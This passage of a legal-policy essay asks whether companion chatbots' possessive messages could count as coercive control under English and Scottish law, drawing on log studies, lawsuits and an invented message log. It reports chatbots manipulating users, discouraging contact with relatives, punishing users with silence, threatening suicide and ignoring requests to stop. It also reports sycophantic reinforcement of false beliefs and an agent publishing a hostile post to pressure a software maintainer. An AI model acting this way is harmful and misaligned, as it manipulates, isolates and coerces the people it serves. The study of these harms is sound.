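Researchers found 10,314 instances of harmful behaviour in excerpts from chatbot conversations that users had posted as screenshots. Of these instances, 16.3 per cent were unwanted sexual behaviour, 6.2 per cent were "control" and 3.5 per cent were "manipulation". Control and manipulation made up about 1.8 and 1.0 per cent of all the excerpts. These are not rates for ordinary use, because people tend to post screenshots of exchanges that are funny, strange or upsetting.

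The categories are also broader than coercive control. In one example of control, a user asked Replika whether to leave work early, and it said yes, "because you want to spend more time with me". Manipulation includes a character asking for a virtual necklace that the user would have to buy. Such requests may exploit a user's affection, but a single request falls far short of domination.

These results describe an old version of Replika, and newer products may behave better or worse. The data stop at around early 2023, when the company removed erotic roleplay after complaints about sexual advances, then restored it for some users about a month later. The later farewell test still found manipulation in 31 per cent of Replika's replies, so the company's changes had not removed every kind of pressure.

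### What large collections of chat logs show

Companies hold the records that could best show how often chatbots behave like this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's general-purpose chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models classified the conversations so that people did not have to read them.

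The study measured what it calls disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not their own, or acting against their own values. A severe risk of false beliefs was the most common of the severe risks, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe forms of the other two were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

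Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same low rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. Risks were concentrated in certain subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

Some of the relationship conversations are directly relevant to isolation. Claude described users' partners as "toxic" or "narcissistic" and gave instructions such as "block them". Some users ended relationships because of these judgements, although Claude had heard only one side. But a victim of coercive control might need exactly this advice. The classification measured whether users were handing over their judgement, not whether the advice was good, so it did not distinguish abusive partners from those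 Claude had misjudged.

Users often invited Claude to take charge. Some addressed it as "Master", asked its permission for routine decisions or asked it to command and punish them. Others depended on it to get through the day, asking questions such as "should I shower or eat first". Where Claude reinforced false beliefs, users usually sought agreement, received it and then built on it. This is much closer to sycophancy than to the conduct of a partner who imposes rules.

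In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk received higher ratings than average. Ratings fell below average only where users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted false beliefs gave higher ratings than average, which suggests that many did not know anything was wrong.

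Training chatbots for approval could encourage disempowering answers, as it does sycophancy. But when Sharma and colleagues tested a standard model that Anthropic uses to score replies, it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged such answers. Their test prompts were artificial, so the result may not hold for real conversations.

The share of rated conversations with at least moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the people giving ratings may also have changed, or become more willing to discuss personal problems. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart.

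The study is limited as evidence about coercive control because it examined each conversation separately and so could not follow one user for weeks. It also covers only Claude, and its rates may not apply to an app that presents itself as a lover. About 60 per cent of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied companion apps on a much smaller scale, using 114 chat histories from 110 adults who used Character.AI or Replika. The latest messages dated from August 2025. Three to five people labelled each history independently, and a label counted if most of them agreed. They found signs of emotional overreliance in 63.2 per cent of histories and harm linked to the chatbot in 10.5 per cent.

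The first figure describes the users' behaviour, not the chatbots', and the most widespread sign was treating the chatbot as a real companion. Signs closer to isolation were much rarer. In five histories the user said the chatbot alone could meet their needs, and in five the user said they had no need to talk to anyone else. Just five histories contained 61 per cent of all the messages the researchers flagged.

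The harm figure covers 12 histories and includes anger or sadness during a conversation as well as lasting problems. Six showed dependency, two showed a loss of autonomy, and one showed human relationships being displaced. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that overreliance caused these harms.

They also left out 41 histories that consisted only of fictional roleplay, because a user's lines in a story may not express the user's own feelings. That was sensible for a study of dependence, but it may have removed some possessive or threatening characters. Half of the remaining users whose records had usable dates had histories that spanned no more than a few hours.

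The team then tested whether openly available AI models could find the 14 signs of overreliance automatically, using the surrounding messages as context. The models did well on 12 but never recognised the other two, which were users saying they had no need to talk to others and users returning to the chatbot compulsively. However, the researchers had only five examples of the first and one of the second. Signs of overreliance were also much more common in the test sets than in real chats, so a working system would probably raise more false alarms.

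Such a detector could help find patterns that message-by-message filters miss. As designed, though, it would flag a user who had become dependent without showing whether the chatbot had encouraged the dependence.

### Messages quoted in lawsuits

The most serious accounts of isolation come from families suing chatbot companies, which contest the allegations. Sewell Setzer's mother, whose case against Character.AI includes the message "Stay loyal to me", alleges that her son withdrew from offline activities as he became attached to a chatbot he experienced as a romantic partner.

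In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. According to their complaint, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother knew only what Adam had let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. The complaint also alleges that when Adam considered leaving a sign of his plans for his family to find, ChatGPT urged him not to.

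The family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who also died by suicide, made a similar allegation in November 2025. According to their complaint, when he felt guilty about not contacting his mother on her birthday, ChatGPT told him that he did not owe anyone his presence just because of a date on the calendar.

A few lines can look different in the full record of a conversation. OpenAI has responded that the excerpts in the Raine complaint need more context and that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. But a chatbot could often recommend a helpline and still, at important moments, discourage someone from confiding in his family.

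Cause is even harder to establish. Whatever is making a person suicidal may also lead them to withdraw from friends and spend more time with a chatbot. Complete logs could at least show whether the withdrawal began before or after the chatbot started to discourage other relationships. The Raine and Shamblin complaints both concern GPT-4o, since withdrawn from ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI's current models behave.

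### Loneliness, support and isolation

Chatbots can also help lonely people. In earlier research, De Freitas and other colleagues had people talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, and found that such chatbots could reduce loneliness, largely because users felt heard. The study was short and used a chatbot the researchers supplied, so it does not show that months with a commercial app would have the same effect.

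One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study told her chatbot that it had saved her and helped to keep her alive. The chatbot had also encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. Another woman's chatbot advised her to see a therapist, but she replied that she could not afford one.

The same person can benefit from a chatbot and become dependent on it. An autistic man told Chen and Hiniker that his companion on the app Kindroid, which claimed to be autistic too, helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. He also said he had tried to leave the app but went back because the characters seemed so lifelike.

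People who are already isolated may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, which makes it difficult to blame the chatbot for their isolation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Those with fewer close contacts were slightly more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using it. More intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall, but people who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves.

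The survey measured these things only once, so it cannot show which came first. Unhappy people may turn to a chatbot for companionship, the chatbot may make its users unhappier, or both.

Surveys of couples also leave cause and effect unclear. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* reports on 2,431 American adults aged 18 to 30. Among those who were dating, engaged or married, 15 per cent regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. The Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* reports that people in relationships who use such chatbots tend to have less stable relationships and poorer communication with their partners, and that most had not fully told their partners about their use. The chatbot may have damaged these relationships, but people in unhappy relationships may also be more likely to want one.

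Randomised trials can separate these explanations. Chen and Hiniker cite a 2026 trial by Jiang and colleagues, which found that for some groups of people, investing in a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from human relationships. This is better evidence of cause than any survey, but it does not show that the chatbot pressed anyone to withdraw, because a pleasant, undemanding companion could take up someone's evenings without sending any jealous messages. To measure the effect of such messages, researchers would have to give some users a possessive chatbot and others an equally engaging but non-possessive one, then follow both groups for months, which would be hard to do ethically.

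## Does this conduct amount to isolation, regulation of daily life and loss of autonomy?

If a man had sent messages like these to his girlfriend, police could match several of them to their guidance. Imagining a human sender makes it possible to test the conduct and its effect before deciding whether a chatbot can have a relationship or commit a crime. With a human sender, words alone could amount to controlling behaviour if he used them to set rules and punish the other person for breaking them. It is much less certain that the messages would have the effect section 76 requires, because someone devoted to the sender may feel no alarm or distress.

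### An invented log of 90 days

This example is fictional, but several of its messages resemble ones that companion chatbots sent to Chen and Hiniker's participants. Maya, aged 24, has a boyfriend, Leo, who lives in another city and communicates with her only in writing. Between 1 March and 29 May they exchange thousands of messages. Most are affectionate or trivial, but the following eleven might worry a friend.

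| Date | Leo's message | What Maya did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | "I've never felt this close to anyone." | Said she felt the same |
| 12 March | "Your sister always leaves you feeling small." | Had just complained about her sister; rang her as usual that week |
| 20 March | "Don't go yet. My evenings are empty without you." | Stayed for another half hour |
| 29 March | "Message me when you get to work and again at one, so I know you're safe." | Did so most days |
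| 8 April | "It's half past one. Who are you with?" | Apologised and explained |
| 17 April | "I'm the only person who really understands you." | Stopped confiding in a friend |
| 25 April | "If you cared about me, you wouldn't go to your sister's this weekend." | Cancelled the visit |
| 4 May | "You didn't check in today, so I don't feel like talking." | Apologised eleven times; he replied the next evening |
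| 13 May | "You always leave when I need you." | Stayed up until two and was late for work |
| 22 May | "Your sister wants to come between us. You don't have to answer her." | Let her sister's calls ring out |
| 29 May | "You don't need anyone but me." | Agreed |

The next table compares each message with the closest example in the UK government's guidance on section 76 and the closest effect or example in the *Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018 Explanatory Notes*.

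| Date | English guidance | Scottish notes | Match for the message alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | None | None | None |
| 12 March | Criticising the victim's friends and associates | Isolation from relatives | Weak |
| 20 March | Manipulating the victim | None | Weak |
| 29 March | Making the victim account for their time | Monitoring daily activities | Partial |
| 8 April | Making the victim account for their time | Monitoring daily activities | Close |
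| 17 April | Manipulating the victim | Making the victim dependent | Weak |
| 25 April | Isolating the victim from family | Isolation from relatives | Partial |
| 4 May | Enforcing rules with punishments | Punishing the victim | Close |
| 13 May | Manipulating the victim | None | Weak |
| 22 May | Isolating the victim from family | Isolation from relatives | Partial |
| 29 May | Isolating the victim from friends and family | Making the victim dependent | Weak |

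Only two messages are close matches, and neither would support a prosecution by itself. But the CPS's guidance for prosecutors, *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, warns that conduct may seem innocent on its own and tells them to consider the cumulative impact of the whole pattern.

The CPS also suggests a way, taken from the College of Policing, to tell an abusive relationship from an ordinary one. Partners often make decisions for each other or have to compromise, but in an abusive relationship the dominant partner's decisions "can become rules that, when broken, lead to consequences for the victim".

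Leo's check-ins follow this pattern. He asked for them on 29 March, demanded an explanation when one was late on 8 April, and stopped speaking to Maya for a day when she missed one on 4 May. The considerate request of 29 March looks like the start of a rule when read with the later messages. His messages about Maya's sister also progressed, from a criticism to a test of loyalty, and then to advice not to answer the phone.

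A court could reasonably find this pattern controlling, but the case would be weaker than those in the English guidance. One of its case studies begins similarly, with Harry asking his boyfriend David why he was spending so much time with new friends and accusing him of cheating. But Harry then hit David, and later threatened to turn David's friends and family against him if he left. Leo used no violence or threats, though the guidance says the offence does not require them.

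### Discouraging contact and preventing it

Leo never stopped Maya from seeing her sister, whereas most official examples of isolation involve some kind of prevention. The Scottish notes mention controlling the victim's movements or access to a phone, refusing to allow visits, and deliberately failing to pass on messages. The English guidance mentions intercepting calls.

Discouraging someone from seeing other people may be enough to count as isolation. The Scottish Act covers behaviour whose purpose or likely effect is to isolate someone, whatever the method. The English guidance lists criticism of the victim's friends as an example of controlling or coercive behaviour.

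Criticism of a relative is hard to classify as isolation because people often criticise each other's relatives and are sometimes right. If Maya's sister really did belittle her, the message of 12 March was fair comment, and a good friend might have sent it. The message of 25 April is different because it makes staying at home a test of whether Maya loves Leo, regardless of how her sister behaves.

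The order of events would help to show whether the messages had any influence. Maya rang her sister as usual in March, cancelled a visit in April and ignored her calls in May. Under the English guidance, relatives can give evidence of isolation, so the sister could describe the change. But a quarrel between the sisters might explain it equally well. A court would also need to see the rest of the log, because it would be hard to say Leo was isolating Maya if he had repeatedly urged her to visit her sister.

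The 2025 paper *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* describes similar behaviour in chatbots as a form of anxious attachment, a psychological term for insecurity about being abandoned. Its examples are frequent anxious messages, distress when the user is offline and hostility to other relationships. A partner who seems needy rather than domineering, as the chatbot does in this description, can still isolate someone, and section 76 does not require an intention to dominate.

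### Rules that a sender cannot enforce

Regulation of daily life is the weakest match for someone who can act only through text. The English guidance describes partners who follow their victims, check their post or turn up at their workplaces. Leo can only ask questions, so if Maya tells him at lunch that she is alone when she is with a friend, he cannot find out.

Some official examples consist mainly of a demand. The Scottish notes include an unreasonable requirement to prepare meals in a particular way at a particular time every day, which is similar to a requirement to send a message at one o'clock. But a demand regulates someone's life only if they have a reason to obey it.

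Leo can punish Maya only by going silent, as he did on 4 May. A chatbot can do the same, as it did to the woman whose AI boyfriend "blocked" her during arguments. The CPS says that prosecutors do not have to prove that breaking a rule had consequences, because the fear of consequences is just as powerful. One day of silence might therefore keep Maya following Leo's rule for months if she dreaded another.

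A court would probably hesitate to treat silence alone as punishment, since many people go quiet after a quarrel. But Leo gave the missed check-in as his reason in a message, which makes the inference easier.

Instructions that the user ignores are weaker still. A chatbot's instruction to a woman to change her dress resembles the Scottish example of controlling what a victim wears. But one of Chen and Hiniker's participants visited her human boyfriend despite her chatbot's jealous notifications, so they did not control her movements. Under the Scottish Act, a failed attempt can still count as abusive if its purpose was to control her. In England and Wales, it would be hard to show a serious effect on her daily life.

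An outsider may not recognise some rules. The Solicitors Journal's *A reflection on 10 years of the offence* reports the College of Policing's view that controlling behaviour is "usually personalised" and may have a meaning that only the victim recognises. "It's half past one" would mean nothing to a stranger, but Maya knows it means she has missed a check-in. A chatbot that remembers a user's routine could produce such messages, and a court might need the user to explain them.

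### When the chatbot can use the user's accounts

Personal agents, which are AI systems that act for a user as well as talk, could come much closer to regulating a user's daily life in the legal sense. Some that launched in 2026 can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

Suppose Leo could use Maya's email, calendar and bank card. He could hide a message from her sister, decline an invitation, cancel a train ticket or see from a card payment that she had bought lunch for two. These acts closely resemble official examples. The Scottish notes mention checking a victim's email, failing to pass on messages and preventing access to money, and the English guidance mentions controlling bank accounts and spending. With this access, Leo would no longer have to persuade Maya to stay at home, and he could check whether she had told him the truth.

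Maya could withdraw his access, but only if she knew how he was using it, and she would not look for an email she had no reason to expect. A prosecutor would need to show a pattern of interference that the user had not requested. An agent that filters out a relative's messages at the user's request would not meet that test, nor would one that loses an email by mistake.

There is some evidence that agents can pressure people other than their own users. McGlynn and colleagues describe an agent that offered code to a software project. When the project's maintainer rejected it, the agent searched the web for information about him and published a hostile blog post to pressure him. They warn that persistent memory, web access and independent decision-making could allow agents to carry out stalking or coercion without a human command at each step.

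### Dependence and subordination

Under the Scottish Act, a relevant effect can be either dependence or subordination. A person is dependent if they cannot easily manage without someone, and subordinate if they have to do what that person wants.

In the Scottish notes' examples, the offender usually creates dependence by taking something away, such as the victim's money or job. Chatbots more often create it by being useful. Sharma and colleagues found that some of the users who relied on Claude for decisions such as whether to shower or eat first also avoided other support, even though Claude recommended it. These users may have lost some independence, but it would be hard to say that the chatbot isolated them.

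Sharma and colleagues measured reliance separately from what they call authority projection, in which a user treats the AI as a superior. The distinction matters because someone could depend heavily on a chatbot while still giving it orders. They found that some users addressed Claude as "Master", while others required Claude to call them "Master" and act as their servant.

Sharma and colleagues consider deference disempowering when it leads someone to believe false things, or to judge or act in ways that do not reflect their own values. They do not regard deference as harmful in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority over them.

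The Scottish notes list taking decisions for the victim "in relation to private, individual matters" as an example of restricting freedom. A chatbot that chooses when a user showers takes such a decision, but at the user's request. A useful test is what happens when the user decides for themselves. If the user ignores the chatbot's advice and it keeps helping, they have not become subordinate. Maya, however, lost Leo's company for a day when she missed a check-in, and spent that day apologising.

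The two conditions can also reinforce each other. The English guidance says that victims may come to believe the offender's negative view of them, and that having fewer options limits their ability to make decisions or leave. After Maya stopped confiding in her friend and answering her sister, she had fewer people to turn to, so Leo's silence would have hurt more and her dependence on him would have made his rule more effective.

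### A user who feels no distress

Leo did not make Maya fear violence, so section 76 would apply only if he caused her serious alarm or distress that disrupted her daily life.

Suppose Maya is miserable. She sleeps badly, cannot concentrate at work in case she misses one o'clock, and avoids her sister because she dreads another argument with Leo. This probably meets the offence's effect element, since the English guidance lists anxiety, having to follow rules and living in fear of punishment "of any kind" as examples of a serious effect.

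Suppose Maya did all the same things happily, like the man who left his football team. She sees the check-ins as a sign of love and does not miss her sister. The charge should then fail unless the prosecution finds evidence of distress. The guidance's examples might suggest that her isolation is enough, but guidance cannot remove a requirement from an Act of Parliament.

McGlynn and colleagues give this difficulty too little weight. They say chatbots have been shown to cause social isolation, anxiety and depression through coercive control, but their main example of isolation is the disputed Raine case.

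The CPS says that a victim who seems to consent to the abuse or collude in it may be coping or trying to reduce the risk to themselves or their children. Prosecutors could therefore argue that Maya's contentment might be a way of avoiding conflict. But they would need evidence, such as a diary or a remark to a colleague, that there was something she was coping with. Otherwise they could treat any happy partner as a victim.

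Distress might appear only when the relationship ends. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who relied heavily on companion chatbots, quotes a user who had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. Limits on the number of messages distressed some Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study.

Such distress shows how much the user needed the chatbot, but not that the chatbot had controlled them. A widow may be unable to work or eat even though her husband never abused her. Section 76 requires the controlling behaviour itself to cause the alarm or distress. Leo's behaviour would be the cause if Maya panicked because he went silent to punish her, but not if she panicked because his phone had broken. The same distinction would apply between a chatbot character that refused to reply as punishment and one that stopped replying because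 of a technical fault.

### Why section 76 depends on the victim's reaction

Section 76's wording about distress and daily activities comes from stalking law. *The Serious Crime Act 2015, s 76* (Wiener, 2022) explains that Parliament created an offence in 2012 for stalking that caused serious alarm or distress with a substantial adverse effect on daily life, and then used it as the template for section 76. The Home Office's examples for the stalking offence included victims who changed their route to work, moved house or installed security equipment.

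People make changes such as taking a different route to work to avoid a stranger or a former partner. Wiener argues that defining coercive control by the victim's response is a mistake, partly because many victims are still in the relationship. The problem would be greater with a chatbot, because a user has no reason to change their route to work to avoid an app on their own phone, and a devoted user is more likely to rearrange the day to spend longer with it.

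The requirement has also caused difficulty in cases between people. The Home Office's *Review of the controlling or coercive behaviour offence* (2021) found that police closed 85 per cent of the offences recorded in 2018/19 because of evidential difficulties, including victims withdrawing. Some of the research it examined identified the need to prove a serious effect as a problem and suggested following Scotland's approach. The government told the UK Parliament that the evidence for this and other proposed changes was limited.

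### The same log under Scottish law

Likely harm is enough in Scotland, so Maya's enjoyment of the attention so far would not decide the case. Several of the Act's relevant effects seem likely here, because Leo monitored Maya's day, punished her for a missed message and encouraged her to cut ties with her sister. A reasonable person could also expect psychological harm. The case would be stronger if Maya had a history of anxiety.

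But if the log contained only the declarations of closeness and the reluctant goodbyes, a court might see an intense relationship that would probably do Maya no harm. The rules, the silence and the messages about her sister distinguish her case from such a relationship.

Leo could also argue that his behaviour was reasonable. The official notes to the *Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018* give the example of someone who keeps a partner away from certain people while the partner recovers from addiction. If Maya were recovering and her sister supplied her with drugs, telling Maya not to answer the phone might be reasonable, but there is no such reason in the log.

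The two laws could therefore produce different results from identical messages. If Maya were miserable, she might have a case in both countries, but if she were happy, she would probably have one only in Scotland, judging by the conduct and its effect alone.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Leo never threatened Maya, so one objection is that he persuaded or manipulated her but did not coerce her. Persuasion gives someone reasons they can consider and reject. Manipulation steers them by exploiting a feeling or weakness, such as guilt. Coercion uses force or a threat so that refusing has bad consequences for them.

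In the log, the criticism of Maya's sister on 12 March could be persuasion, and the complaint about empty evenings is mild manipulation. The silence on 4 May comes closest to coercion, because it punished Maya for missing one check-in and implied that missing another would bring the same punishment.

Section 76 covers controlling behaviour as well as coercive behaviour, and the English guidance lists manipulation among its examples. A sequence of manipulative messages could therefore form part of a pattern of control without any explicit threat.

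But manipulation alone should not be enough. Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's urge to build and maintain relationships, to benefit the product rather than the user. The term also covers older tricks, such as a pop-up designed to shame someone for declining an offer. Such a pop-up may be deceptive, but it does not control anyone's life. If a chatbot pleads with a user to stay but nothing follows when the user leaves, its conduct is closer to the pop-up than to Leo's check-ins.

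The assessment would change if Leo had explicitly threatened on 13 May to kill himself if Maya left. The English guidance describes suicide threats as a way to stop victims leaving, and the Scottish notes give threats of self-harm as an example of frightening behaviour. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants received such a threat from a chatbot.

Part of the reason for taking suicide threats seriously would not apply to a chatbot. The English guidance cites research that links such threats to domestic homicide. It also cites Thames Valley police records in which people who committed serious domestic assaults were nearly three times as likely to be suicidal as other violent offenders. A chatbot's suicide threat can frighten a user, but it does not suggest that the chatbot will attack them.

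### Closing the app

A chatbot's user can also close the app, usually without facing the obstacles that stop many victims of domestic abuse from leaving safely. According to the English guidance, victims may need housing or money, share children with the offender or fear greater violence if they go.

This difference matters, but neither offence requires that the victim be unable to leave. Leo lives in another city, and Maya could block his number in seconds. If his conduct were otherwise controlling, her failure to block him would not make it lawful. Section 76 applies to couples who live apart and to former partners, so the possibility of physical separation is not a defence.

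Some chatbot users find it hard to leave. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed its support, but its response to her farewell made her "second-guess everything". When she logged in again several years later for the study, it told her it had missed her.

People can find it hard to give something up, such as games or television, without being controlled by it. A prosecutor would have to show that the chatbot's conduct helped keep the user there, for example by punishing attempts to leave. In the short experiments on farewells, pleading delayed people by less than two minutes on average, which is not strong evidence that they felt trapped.

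Because users can easily leave a chatbot, many cases would fail on the facts. Someone who closes an app and forgets about it has probably not suffered a serious effect and is unlikely to have obeyed its rules out of fear. The argument that users can leave would be weaker for someone who had lost touch with everyone else, or who relied on an AI agent to run their email and finances.

### Personas and role-play

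A user may have asked for the behaviour. If Maya had written Leo's persona and described him as a jealous boyfriend who expected regular check-ins, his messages would be what she had asked for. Even if she hadn't written a persona, she might have complained about her sister until he agreed with her.

Between two people, an agreement like this would make the conduct look much less like control. But someone who asks a partner to act jealous for an evening has not agreed to give up her family, and her agreement in March doesn't prove that she still wanted the behaviour in May. The most important evidence would be what happened when she objected.

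Some chatbots carried on after being told to stop. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion to stop making sexual comments while they acted out making dinner. It apologised and then started again. McGlynn and colleagues examined the published safety documents for ChatGPT and Replika and found no description of a way to detect that a user was uncomfortable or had withdrawn consent. Replika's documents described five categories for messages (safe, unsafe, romantic, insult and self-harm), none of which was designed to detect either.

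The argument from consent is also weaker when someone else wrote the persona. The user whose Character.AI companion threatened suicide had chosen a character who seemed like a gentleman, which was not a request for abuse.

Role-play also raises the question of whether the chatbot was addressing the user at all. If Maya and Leo were writing a story in which a jealous husband forbids his wife to see her sister, his orders would apply to the wife in the story, not to Maya.

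The log is different because it concerns Maya's own sister, lunch break and plans. The same distinction applies to two of Chen and Hiniker's examples. In one, a chatbot played a professor fixated on a male student in an imaginary classroom. In the other, a chatbot sent notifications asking where a woman was when she had gone to see her boyfriend in real life. The second is better evidence of an attempt to control someone's life.

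Companion chatbots do not always separate fact from fiction. When one participant sent her chatbot a photograph from a trip, it recommended a real restaurant nearby and claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. She knew the business trip was invented, but the exchange made her feel less lonely. Another participant's chatbot told her that its existence was "simply the truth".

A user may fear a character even when she knows it is fictional, as the suicide threat showed. But films frighten people too, so fear alone would not prove abuse. To decide whether a chatbot's replies were still part of a story, a court would need to see the persona's instructions and the user's messages as well as the replies. The same three lines about a jealous boyfriend could come from a story the user was enjoying or from a conversation she had repeatedly tried to stop.

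## Must there be an intimate relationship, and could a chatbot be in one?

Maya and Leo were a couple, so a prosecutor could assume their relationship. If Leo were a chatbot, the prosecutor would have to prove an intimate relationship, and the case would probably fail there. Whether the law should require such a relationship is more debatable. Critics want some of the present offences to cover domination outside couples and families, and France already punishes such domination.

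### The words "with each other"

The *Domestic Abuse Act 2021* set out the current list of people who count as "personally connected" under section 76. Besides spouses, fiancés, relatives and co-parents, it includes people who "are, or have been, in an intimate personal relationship with each other". Only this last category could describe a user and a chatbot. A user who became engaged to a companion chatbot would not count as a fiancé, because the two could not legally marry.

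Parliament did not define "intimate personal relationship". A relationship that exists entirely online could probably qualify, because section 76 does not require two people to meet, live together or have sex.

A brief relationship might qualify too. The Family Law Act 1996, which allows courts in England and Wales to make protective orders, covers an intimate personal relationship only if it was "of significant duration". Section 76 does not contain those words, so a prosecutor could argue that a few weeks might be enough.

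One-sided relationships are harder to fit within the definition, because the two people must be in a relationship "with each other". A fan who believes he is a singer's boyfriend is not in a relationship with her. Unlike the singer, a companion chatbot answers its user, remembers what he said last week and tells him it loves him.

The chatbot's lack of feelings may not be decisive either. Suppose a fraudster spends six months online pretending to love a woman to get money from her. It would be odd if he could escape a charge of coercive control by proving he had never cared about her. A court would more likely ask whether the two had behaved as a couple, and a chatbot can imitate that behaviour well.

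But the fraudster is a person, and "each other" implies two people. To treat a chatbot as Maya's partner, a court would have to accept software as a party to an intimate relationship. The other categories listed are marriage, civil partnership, engagement, kinship and parenthood, all of which exist only between human beings. Courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific ones around it, which would count against including a chatbot.

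The wording in New South Wales is less open to argument. The offender must be the victim's intimate partner and an adult, which NSW Parliament's *Crimes Legislation Amendment (Coercive Control) Bill 2022* (2022) defines as "an individual who is 18 years of age or older". "Individual" ordinarily means a human being. Scotland's definition of a partner also covers people in an intimate personal relationship with each other, so it raises the same difficulty as section 76.

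McGlynn and colleagues are therefore probably right that a relationship with a chatbot is unlikely to qualify. They also suggest that it perhaps should not, and there are reasons to agree. A court that declared a chatbot to be someone's intimate partner would lend its authority to the impression that companion apps try to create. It would also stretch a criminal law beyond what people could have expected it to cover.

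### Huntington's argument from family law

Clare Huntington, a professor of family law at Columbia University, argues in *AI Companions and Family Law* that a relationship with an AI companion is a relationship because it feels like one to the user. People become attached to these companions, and attachment makes them vulnerable to abuse and exploitation, as it does between human beings.

Huntington then answers the objection that relationships are a private matter. Family law already intervenes in them, to support good relationships and to deal with abusive or neglectful ones. In the published version of her article, *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law*, she argues that the state has the same interests in relationships between people and AI. Family law also often has to correct an imbalance of power between two people, and she thinks regulators should do the same for the imbalance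 between technology companies and their users.

This is why telling users that they are talking to a machine may not be enough. In Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, Huntington says that disclosure rules address the danger of confusing a chatbot with a human, but that the bigger danger is attachment.

Huntington claims less than her terminology might suggest. She accepts that the relationship is not reciprocal and that the user has only the illusion of being loved. She also says she is not proposing to treat chatbots like spouses, siblings or children, and that the law may need a new category for them.

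Huntington's position is therefore compatible with that of McGlynn and colleagues, because she gives a reason for regulating companion chatbots while they interpret an existing offence. A regulator can consider how users typically respond to a product and write rules for everyone who sells it, but a criminal charge concerns one victim. If that person's feelings were enough to create the relationship, an offender could be in an intimate relationship without knowing it.

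### Is the relationship really with the company?

*The Law of Attachment* also remarks that users who feel close to a chatbot are "actually in a relationship with a tech company". If that were legally true, the provider might be the missing second person in the relationship.

There is good evidence that providers have power over these relationships. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) is a study of people who had companions on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. It draws on 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about AI partners, a survey of 43 people and interviews with 13. Participants found the companies' changes, such as new safety restrictions and the withdrawal of older models, more disruptive than the opinions of friends, online communities or the public.

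This finding may be stronger because the researchers began the study after a backlash against OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025. But a provider can change a companion's manner overnight, stop it from talking about sex or withdraw it altogether, and it is hard to think of a friend or relative with comparable influence.

However, having power over someone's partner does not make a company their partner. Some people in the study responded to changes by moving their companion to another company's chatbot. They evidently thought their relationship was with the character, and that the company only hosted it.

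A companion chatbot's user is attached to the persona, but the provider decides how the persona behaves and collects the subscription. In a human couple, the person the victim loves also makes the rules. Even if a court treated every message as the provider's own act, the prosecution would still have to show that the user had an intimate personal relationship with the provider. A customer contract would not be enough, and few users would describe their relationship with a company such as OpenAI as intimate.

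### Why the offences cover partners and relatives

The relationship requirement in section 76 partly reflects a gap in older law. Prosecutors could already use the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 against strangers and former partners, but the Court of Appeal was reluctant to apply it to couples who were still together. In *R v Widdows* (2011), the court said that the Act's offence of putting someone in fear of violence was not normally suitable for incidents in a long and mostly affectionate relationship that both people wanted to continue. Parliament created section 76 four years later to cover continuing relationships. That it limited the offence to partners and relatives is therefore weak evidence that it considered domination by anyone else harmless.

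The requirement also reflects the theory behind the offence. Stark explained coercive control through inequality between men and women, and recorded cases in New South Wales fit that pattern. SBS's *Why landmark coercive control laws have only led to a handful of charges* reports that women were 94 per cent of recorded victims there, and that 92 per cent of incidents involved a female victim and a male alleged offender. But the offence covers only intimate partners, so these figures do not measure who dominates whom in other relationships.

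Some domestic abuse organisations think the New South Wales offence covers too few relationships. In its response to the draft law, Community Legal Centres NSW (2022) asked the government to include every "domestic relationship" recognised by the state's law on protective orders. Domestic Violence NSW has also called for the offence to cover family and other relationships. The government was reviewing the offence by August 2026, the date of Korosi's *Submission to the Statutory Review of the NSW Coercive Control Law* (2026). Wider coverage would help people abused by relatives or carers, but the offence would still require a human offender.

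Others worry that extending the offence would dilute it. The most detailed discussion is in the Parliament of Victoria's *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026), the report of an inquiry into cults in the Australian state. It records warnings that extending family violence law to cover groups could make the law unclear, lead police to mistake victims for perpetrators, and divert attention and money from family violence services. The committee rejected the idea because of these risks, even though it believed that cults cause severe harm by similar methods.

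The objection is stronger for chatbots than for cults. Cults have human leaders who can threaten their followers, but companion apps pose no physical danger to their users, who are mostly men. If the definition covered these apps, police who still struggle to recognise coercive control between partners would have to investigate software with the same specialist staff. The term might also lose some of its force for the public if it applied both to a woman who is afraid to go home and to a man whose app sends reproachful messages when he logs off.

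### Dependence instead of romance

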